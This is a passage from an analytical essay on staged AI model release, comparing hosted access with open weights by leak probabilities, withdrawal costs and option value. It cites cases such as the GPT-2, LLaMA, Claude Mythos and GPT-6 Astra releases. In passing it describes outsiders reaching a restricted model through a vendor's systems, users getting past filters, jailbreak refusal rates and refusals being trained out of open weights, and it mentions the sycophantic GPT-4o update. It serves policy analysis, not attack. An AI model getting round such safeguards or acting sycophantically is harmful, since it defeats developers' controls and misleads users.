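A developer can instead let everyone use the model but hold back some of its abilities with filters. Vetted people get a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone who gets past the public filters gains abilities the developer was holding back for a later step. The developer can repair the filters, but it may not know that anyone got through.

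The steps can also differ in what people receive. At first they may get only the model's answers. The developer might then let them fine-tune the model on its servers. Customers could train away some of its refusals, but the developer can still delete the altered model. If the developer hands over the weights, recipients have a working copy that the developer cannot reach. Even if only 100 people receive the weights, the developer can't end the release as it could by revoking 100 passwords.

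### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news and automated abuse. It withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, which it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not describe its approach as a staged release until May. Some researchers thought the caution sensible, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

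OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not undo a release and could only withhold the next version.

Meanwhile, four research groups studied GPT-2. Partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, used the larger versions through a secure interface, or both (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to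 publish the full model. By then it also had little left to withhold, because the 774-million version, published in August, accounted for more than three quarters of the rise from 6.07 to 6.91.

### LLaMA and its approved researchers

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The upload made the weights available to anyone, not only the researchers Meta had approved. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

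That June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the leak had been predictable (Hawley, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead. The number matters because a leak from a group of 50 would suggest poor vetting, but with several thousand people a leak is likely even if nearly all of them are careful.

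After the leak, Meta said it would keep its open research practices (Fortune, 2023). In July 2023 it offered the weights of its next model, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted the licence.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept the weights when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model through its own API and three cloud companies, but only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to defend important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, and wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

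Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says they got in through the systems of an Anthropic vendor, apparently with some help from a contractor's employee. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's systems. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the group used the model to build simple websites, so it may have done no harm. But that account comes largely from the group itself, and people with worse intentions would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

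Anthropic first invited about 50 organisations to the programme. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it gave the partners Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public. After the government's suspension of both models ended, Anthropic announced that it would extend Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities to more security teams (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Since 6 October, six months after the first invitations, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

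### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "critical" cyber ability. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Four days later, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had split Daybreak, its programme for security teams, into two tiers and given members of the higher tier a more capable cyber model.

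OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a critical model, if suitably equipped, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. OpenAI therefore released Astra in stages, limiting both who could use it and what they could use it for. Selected organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue, Daybreak's tier for defenders, was to get that access next.

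For everyone else, OpenAI relied on Astra's refusals and on filters around the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That left the filters to stop about one attempt in 12.

In November OpenAI offered a version of Astra trained for security work to selected members of Daybreak Red, whose work includes simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates this model critical too and plans to offer it to every customer in that programme. The model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Two months after holding back Astra's strongest cyber functions, OpenAI was preparing to give a stronger model to a wider group.

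### The chance that somebody leaks

If each of n recipients leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 40 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 69 recipients, it passes 50%.

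| Recipients | Each leaks with 0.1% | Each leaks with 1% | Each leaks with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as many as GPT-2's research partners) | 0.4% | 3.9% | 19% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33% | 87% |
| 200 (roughly Glasswing after June) | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

It is hard to decide whom to count. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), security chief David Lindner pointed out that although only about 40 companies had access, thousands of their employees probably did too. If 4,000 people had access and each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would again be 33%, because when q is small that chance depends almost entirely on n × q. Even a full count of the partners' staff would have missed the reported route into Mythos Preview, which was through one of Anthropic's vendors.

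Recipients are also not independent. If all 40 companies depend on the same contractor, and only the contractor can leak, the chance of a leak is 1%, but a leak may expose every company's access at once. When recipients share a weakness like this, the formula overestimates the chance of a leak and underestimates how much access a leak would expose.

In practice, differences in recipients' security matter more than small changes in their number. If 39 firms each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model and one careless firm has a 30% chance, the overall chance of a leak is 33%. Leaving out the careless firm cuts it to 3.8%. An intruder who can try one firm after another will also look for the weakest, so a developer gains more from checking every recipient's security than from removing a few recipients.

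The probability q that a given recipient leaks the file may itself rise with the number of recipients n, because a leaker among 5,000 people can expect to go unnoticed, while the developer could probably trace a leak among five. Giving each recipient a copy with its own mark would restore some of the fear of being caught, provided the marks survive compression and fine-tuning.

### Why a password can be cancelled and a file cannot

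A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own server, because the server checks the user's password or access key with every request. Once the developer cancels the key, the next request fails, and the user keeps only the answers already received. The developer can't cut off someone who has the weights file, because the model then runs without that check, even on a computer disconnected from the internet.

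However, the developer has to notice a theft before it can cancel the stolen key. The outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks before the public heard of it. Suppose Heron's maker gives 40 firms keys, each with a 1% chance of leaking, and takes 14 days to notice and cancel a leaked one. The chance that at least one leaks is about 33%, so the expected length of outside access is 0.33 × 14, or about 4.6 days. If the maker gave the firms the weights instead, outsiders could use a leaked copy indefinitely. Counting only the three months before rivals offer an equivalent, the expected length of outside access would be 0.33 × 91, or about 30 days.

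This comparison makes passwords look a little safer than they are, because someone with one day of access to Heron might find flaws in a dozen banks' software.

### What developers learn between stages

Solaiman writes that the time between stages is meant for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, and that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months. Astra's first customers were to have the model only a few days before paying users. A developer can learn in that time that a filter annoys people, but can hardly study what criminals do with the model.

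A first stage with no observed misuse is also limited evidence that a wider release would be safe. If 1.5% of all users were malicious, 200 people chosen at random would include none of them about 5% of the time. A developer that sees no misuse among 200 users therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of 1.5%, or 30,000 of Heron's two million users. The good behaviour of Glasswing's partners is very weak evidence of how the public would behave, because Anthropic picked organisations with good reasons to protect software rather than choosing at random.

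Such partners can teach a developer how useful the model is. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic had learned that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. It shifted its support towards fixing them. This helped defenders and gave Anthropic a reason to admit more organisations.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model despite some unwelcome findings during its staged release. One partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In August OpenAI had thought that software for detecting machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI admitted was too low for the detector to be used alone.

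OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, but it had looked mainly at public forums. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Their stronger reason to proceed was that determined people could replicate the model whether or not OpenAI published it, as some already had. OpenAI also wanted to finish the staged release to give other developers a complete example. That is a fair purpose for an experiment, but it made OpenAI less likely to stop halfway.

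In these four cases, developers delayed steps, but none chose to reverse one because of what it had learned from a stage. OpenAI's delay in August is the best evidence that a developer will wait at all, and it was prompted by internal tests, not the experience of early users. The suspension of Mythos 5 in June reversed a stage, but the government ordered it. Perhaps no problem serious enough to justify a reversal came to light. Outsiders could judge this better if developers said in advance what findings would make them stop. In August 2019 OpenAI said only that a partner's findings or malicious use "could change" its plan.

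*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that fear. A board could also have decided who should get Mythos Preview. Tech Brew relays that CISA, the US agency that protects critical networks, initially had no access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

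### Pressure to take the next step

At each stage of a release, some people who would pay for access don't have it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that when paying users complained about the wait for Astra, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* notes that Anthropic expanded Glasswing soon after announcing plans for a stock-market listing. The timing alone doesn't show that investors influenced the decision, and Anthropic also had a good public reason for the expansion, which was to protect more power, water and hospital systems.

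Delay also costs money. OpenAI says its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays" in its research. It accepted both for weeks, which suggests that a company in this race can sometimes slow down.

Some of the pressure to loosen limits comes from defenders. Security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The complaint is strong if the open models are good enough for the attack, but weaker for abilities that only the restricted model has, since attackers don't have those yet either.

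Rivals make that advantage temporary. OpenAI released its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A developer that believes this will see its current stage as a head start for defenders and will want to use it before rivals catch up.

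Heron's figures show how the incentive changes. Suppose that limiting Heron to 50 firms prevents $10 million of crime a month until a rival releases an equivalent model, which happens at a constant rate and takes three months on average. The chance that no rival has done so after three months is e⁻¹, or 37%, so by then the limit prevents an expected $3.7 million of crime a month. The company still gives up almost all of the $15 million a month that its 3,000 customers would pay. Revenue is a poor measure of Heron's value to society, but the company's managers see it every month, and the harm they prevent does not appear in their accounts.

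A developer's newer models can also overtake a restricted one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber ability. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% when Anthropic ran it without safeguards. The public can now use the stronger model without being vetted, although its filters block that ability as long as they hold.

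## API access, staged release and open weights compared

Heron's maker has to choose a form of release before it knows which of the five routes will cause trouble. It could offer hosted access to everyone on 1 March, start with 50 vetted firms and admit everyone else on 1 June, or publish the weights on 1 March and run its own service alongside them. The table shows how much each route would weaken a later withdrawal, and why. The first column also lists the measure that each route mainly changes.

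| Route (measure it changes) | Staged release, while only 50 firms have hosted access | Hosted access for everyone | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of published weights (residual access) | None. The file stays on controlled servers | None. The file stays on controlled servers | Complete. Users reposted WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it |
| Theft (residual access, for the thief) | Low. Few sites hold the weights | Moderate. More sites, staff and outgoing data give a thief more openings | Irrelevant. Nobody needs to steal a free file |
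| Distillation (residual access, replacement time) | Low. Fifty known customers produce few answers, and the developer can trace them | Moderate. A distiller can collect billions of tokens in days, but its student is usually weaker | High. Anyone can run the teacher without limits, see its probabilities and continue after the withdrawal |
| Demonstration effect (replacement time) | Moderate. The announcement and the partners' results show that the ability exists | High. Sales also show that customers will pay | High. Rivals can also study the model's design |
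| Dependence (withdrawal cost) | Low. Fifty firms have to switch | High. Protests brought GPT-4o back within a day | Low. Anyone with a copy can carry on |

Stopping time doesn't appear in the first column because the five routes barely affect it. It depends mostly on how many companies serve the model.

The ratings for published copies are the most certain because they are based on actual takedowns. The ratings for theft are based mostly on expert judgement. The ratings for the demonstration effect are the least certain because rivals' plans are private.

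A staged release keeps its low ratings only while it is at an early stage. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company took its GLM-5.3 model through all three forms of release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations, at which point the ratings in the last column applied.

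### Withdrawal after 3, 30 and 365 days

Suppose Heron's maker discovers a serious danger and withdraws Heron after 3, 30 or 365 days. Firms sign up at the steady pace that brought in 3,000 by 1 June. Losing Heron costs $25,000 per firm in switching and refunds, or $5,000 in refunds alone if the weights are open. A free equivalent appears four to seven months after the release, the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for cyber skills. The figures for residual access are guesses about what outsiders could do after training models on the answers they had saved.

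| Form of release | Withdrawn after | Stopping time | Residual access | Replacement time | Withdrawal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 3 days | 2 hours | under 0.01 | 4 to 7 months | $1 million |
| Staged | 30 days | 2 hours | 0.01 | 3 to 6 months | $1 million |
| Staged | 365 days | 26 hours | 0.25 | 0 | $220 million |
| Hosted | 3 days | 26 hours | 0.05 | 4 to 7 months | $2 million |
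| Hosted | 30 days | 26 hours | 0.10 | 3 to 6 months | $24 million |
| Hosted | 365 days | 26 hours | 0.30 | 0 | $300 million |
| Open weights | 3 days | 26 hours | 1 | 0 | $0.5 million |
| Open weights | 30 days | 26 hours | 1 | 0 | $5 million |
| Open weights | 365 days | 26 hours | 1 | 0 | $60 million |

After three days of hosted access, about 100 firms have signed up, and few of them have rebuilt anything around Heron. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after about the same length of time. Withdrawing Heron at this point is easy and leaves little behind except the answers that people have saved. Someone who had prepared questions in advance could already have enough answers to train another model on them. If the weights were open, three days would be far more time than anyone needed to copy them, and the company could do little more than close its own website.

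After 30 days, about 980 firms use the hosted service, and a distiller may hold between 23 and 116 billion tokens. A rival that wants to match Heron, instead of training a weaker student, needs a new training run. Epoch AI supposes this would take about three months even for a company that instantly knew how to reproduce the leader's methods. Most people who want Heron's skill would therefore have to wait until the summer. The staged release has served the same 50 firms throughout, so it has become no harder to undo.

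If Heron's weights had been public for those 30 days, somebody would probably have trained away its refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because one professional team can publish an unsafe version for everyone.

After 365 days, free equivalents of Heron have existed for five to eight months. Withdrawing the hosted model would cost $300 million and do little to hinder criminals, who could use the equivalents instead. The staged release is in almost the same position because it became an ordinary hosted release in June.

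Withdrawing a model can still work after a year if the fault is specific to that model. If Heron often called unsafe code safe, for example, rival models probably wouldn't share the fault, and shutting Heron down would end the harm. OpenAI removed a fault of this kind when it rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Replacement time matters when the danger comes from an ability that other developers are also pursuing.

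A company that releases a model's weights can do no more about the model on day 365 than on day 3. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, with red meaning the risk is unacceptable. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they argue, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, which would include hosting sites and software makers. They therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

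### Option value

Economists have a way to value the ability to change course. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can restore the land afterwards, but people will learn more about what it is worth. Leaving it alone for now has an extra value, because the owner can still act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Claude Henry published a similar analysis, also in 1974.

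In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business. In their example, a firm is deciding whether to build a widget factory, whose cost it could never recover, and the price of widgets will either rise or fall next year. By waiting, the firm can build if the price rises and keep its money if it falls. The chance to invest later resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

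Environmental economists and investment theorists described this value differently. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that they were calculating the same thing:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the later payoffs from two choices, such as building and not building, and E is the probability-weighted average. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose now, knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, because the person who knows the facts can always make the same choice as the other. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing uncertain benefits with their average.

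### A release decision in two periods

Suppose that a new model is harmless with probability 0.9 and then brings a benefit of 10 in every period it is available. With probability 0.1 it is harmful and causes a loss of 60 in every period. There are two periods, and everybody learns the truth at the end of the first. While nobody knows which kind of model it is, a period of availability is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

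| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hosted access, fully reversible | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Wait one period | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With open weights, the second period is worth 3 again, because a harmful model stays in circulation. With hosted access, the developer switches off a harmful model, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value is 9 − 3 = 6, which equals the advantage of hosted access over open weights.

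Waiting preserves the same option but gives up the first period's payoff of 3. Its total of 9 also depends on the developer learning whether the model is dangerous without releasing it. Arrow and Fisher assumed this kind of learning, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. That assumption is reasonable if the developer's own testers will find the danger in the laboratory. If only public use would reveal it, the developer faces the same gamble one period later, and waiting is worth 3, the least of all the choices. Delay can also close options, because, as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy may be irreversible too.

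Few hosted releases are fully reversible. If outsiders keep a share r of the capability after withdrawal, a harmful model still causes a loss of 60r in the second period. Multiplied by the 0.1 chance that the model is harmful, this lowers the value of the hosted release to

12 − 6r

With Heron's residual access of 0.15, the result is 11.1. If residual access is 0.5, the result is 9, the same as from waiting, and if it is 1, the result is 6, the same as from publishing the weights.

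Dependence on the model also lowers the value of a hosted release. If withdrawing the model causes a loss of k, and the developer has to withdraw it one time in ten, the value drops by a further 0.1k. A loss of 20 would reduce Heron's value from 11.1 to 9.1. Once k exceeds 60 × (1 − r), which is 51 for Heron, the loss from withdrawal is greater than the harm it prevents. The developer would then do better to leave a harmful model running, and the hosted release is worth 6.

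### When openness is worth more

The example has so far treated the benefit as equal in every form of release. Open weights may bring more, because people can run the model on private data, adapt it to a neglected language or study how it works. If that raises the benefit from 10 to 14 a period, publishing the weights is worth

2 × (0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 60) = 13.2

This is better than the 12 from hosted access, even though nobody can withdraw the model. The ranking reverses if the benefit exceeds about 13.3, but nobody knows whether it does for real models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer the models' value from research on open science and open-source software.

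But the developer can also host the model for one period, then publish the weights if the model proves harmless. This is worth 3 in the first period and 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 in the second, a total of 15.6, which is more than either simple choice. The economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) includes both this advantage and API income in the value of a closed model.

Hosting first gives up 3.6 in value because users go without the extra benefits of openness for a period. Residual access reduces the total as before, to 15.6 − 6r, so immediate publication is better if r is above 0.4. The developer also has to learn about the relevant risks while it hosts the model, and watching customers may reveal nothing about what people could do after retraining it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to try malicious fine-tuning themselves before an open release.

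### When rivals catch up quickly

Suppose that the model is harmful, the developer withdraws it, and a rival offers an equivalent the same day. The losses continue with the rival's model, and the hosted release is worth 6, as if r were 1. If the equivalent is available for only a share s of the second period, r in the formula becomes

s + r × (1 − s)

For Heron, with an equivalent arriving halfway through the period, that is 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.575, and the hosted release is worth 8.55.

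A fast rival can also reduce the value of waiting. If the rival would have appeared on that day anyway, holding the model back doesn't prevent the second-period loss, and the value of waiting falls from 9 to 3. If the rival succeeded only because it had learned from the release, the value stays at 9. A developer that says "others will build it anyway" is claiming to be in the first case.

Substitutes also reach different groups at different speeds, as Commey insists. If a group finds one at a rate λ, the capability that publication adds for it after t years, compared with keeping the model restricted, is

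q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the many separate defenders. After one year publication has added 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, the defenders gain more. Casual criminals are in a different position. They have almost no way to find a substitute on their own, so publication gives them nearly the full q.

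Commey then compares four policies by subtracting harms from benefits over time. With the assumed starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years, with a score of −1.067. Publishing at once with safeguards is almost as good (−1.112), permanent hosted control is worse (−1.459), and publishing with minimal restrictions is worst (−1.955).

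These scores depend heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards came first in 43.6%, the defenders' head start in 31.3%, hosted control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Hosted control's share rose to 32.3% when Commey let the values vary more widely and fell to 7.7% when they varied less. Commey warns against reading the shares as probabilities, but they are useful for seeing which assumptions favor each option. Hosted control came first in 38.2% of the cases in which casual misuse was most severe and 2.5% of those in which misuse was mildest. It also did better when attackers were slow to find substitutes.

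### How reversible is hosted access?

The value of hosting a model therefore depends on residual access and replacement time, and people interpret the evidence about them in two ways.

Arguably, a hosted release is nearly as hard to undo as publishing the weights, because a distiller can save the outputs it needs within days, train a student model on them and publish it. Anthropic warns that the abilities then spread beyond any single government's control. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open models for use in Ukraine. If those models gained some of their ability from Claude, closing accounts wouldn't let Anthropic remove that ability from them.

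Open models may already substitute for closed ones in some abilities. Zhang reports that OpenAI's own tests, run before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, put that model 1.2 percentage points behind the company's best closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models of the time did about as well. Judging by that test, withdrawing the closed model for its biological knowledge would then have changed little.

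Copying through distillation is the weaker part of this case. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that DeepSeek sent Claude the fewest requests of the three companies Anthropic accused, yet is among China's strongest developers. Sokhansanj wants the Commerce Department's AI testers to test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open models already offer the same help.

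The DeepSeek example does less to rescue hosted access than it seems to. If DeepSeek became strong without many of Claude's answers, then withdrawing Claude would not have held it back either. (It may also have learned from other companies' models, which Anthropic's count would miss.)

On the other reading, the months before a substitute arrives are valuable because the developer can still cut off most of the people who have the ability, and defenders can repair software. Epoch AI finds that the gap between open models and the best closed ones has stayed roughly constant.

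*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to estimate how long such a head start should last. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or compare the patched software with the old version to work out what changed. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of succeeding, which a better model raises.

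When the attacker and defender got each new model at the same time, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Claude Mythos Preview, while the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender got Mythos Preview 24 weeks early and the attacker had only Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency fell back to 0.27. Twenty-four weeks was the best head start in the main calculation. Landolt and colleagues compare this early access with Project Glasswing, through which Mozilla reportedly fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model.

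The 168-day figure is much less certain than the direction of the result. It comes from a game with two software flaws, and with only one, the typical best head start was 84 days. The figure also depends on how much each week of delay hurts the laboratory, which the researchers set within the range where the answer wasn't obvious. Their estimates of what each model can do came from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. No attacker in the game gets the new model early, whereas outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it.

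A head start helps only if defenders finish in time. Commey gives the chance that they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. Under that assumption, the 168-day head start from Landolt and colleagues has a 58% chance of succeeding. The chance drops to 37% if attackers need only three months. In one of Commey's examples, attackers need three months and defenders need two years, and a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for real defenders or attackers.

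Much of the disagreement about whether hosted access is reversible arises because people don't specify whom a withdrawal should stop. A criminal without engineers or chips loses a hosted model when the developer shuts it down, and has to wait until somebody publishes an equivalent. But a well-funded laboratory may already have trained a student model that keeps much of the original's ability, and an intelligence service may have stolen the weights, so a withdrawal may achieve little against either, even at first. Hosted access is therefore more reversible than open weights, but only for some people and only for a while.

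The sooner a developer notices the danger, the more of that time it can use. If the damage is $10 million a month, as assumed earlier, and a free equivalent appears five and a half months after the release, withdrawing Heron after one month prevents about $40 million of damage and costs $24 million. Withdrawing it after five months prevents about $4 million of damage and costs more than $120 million.
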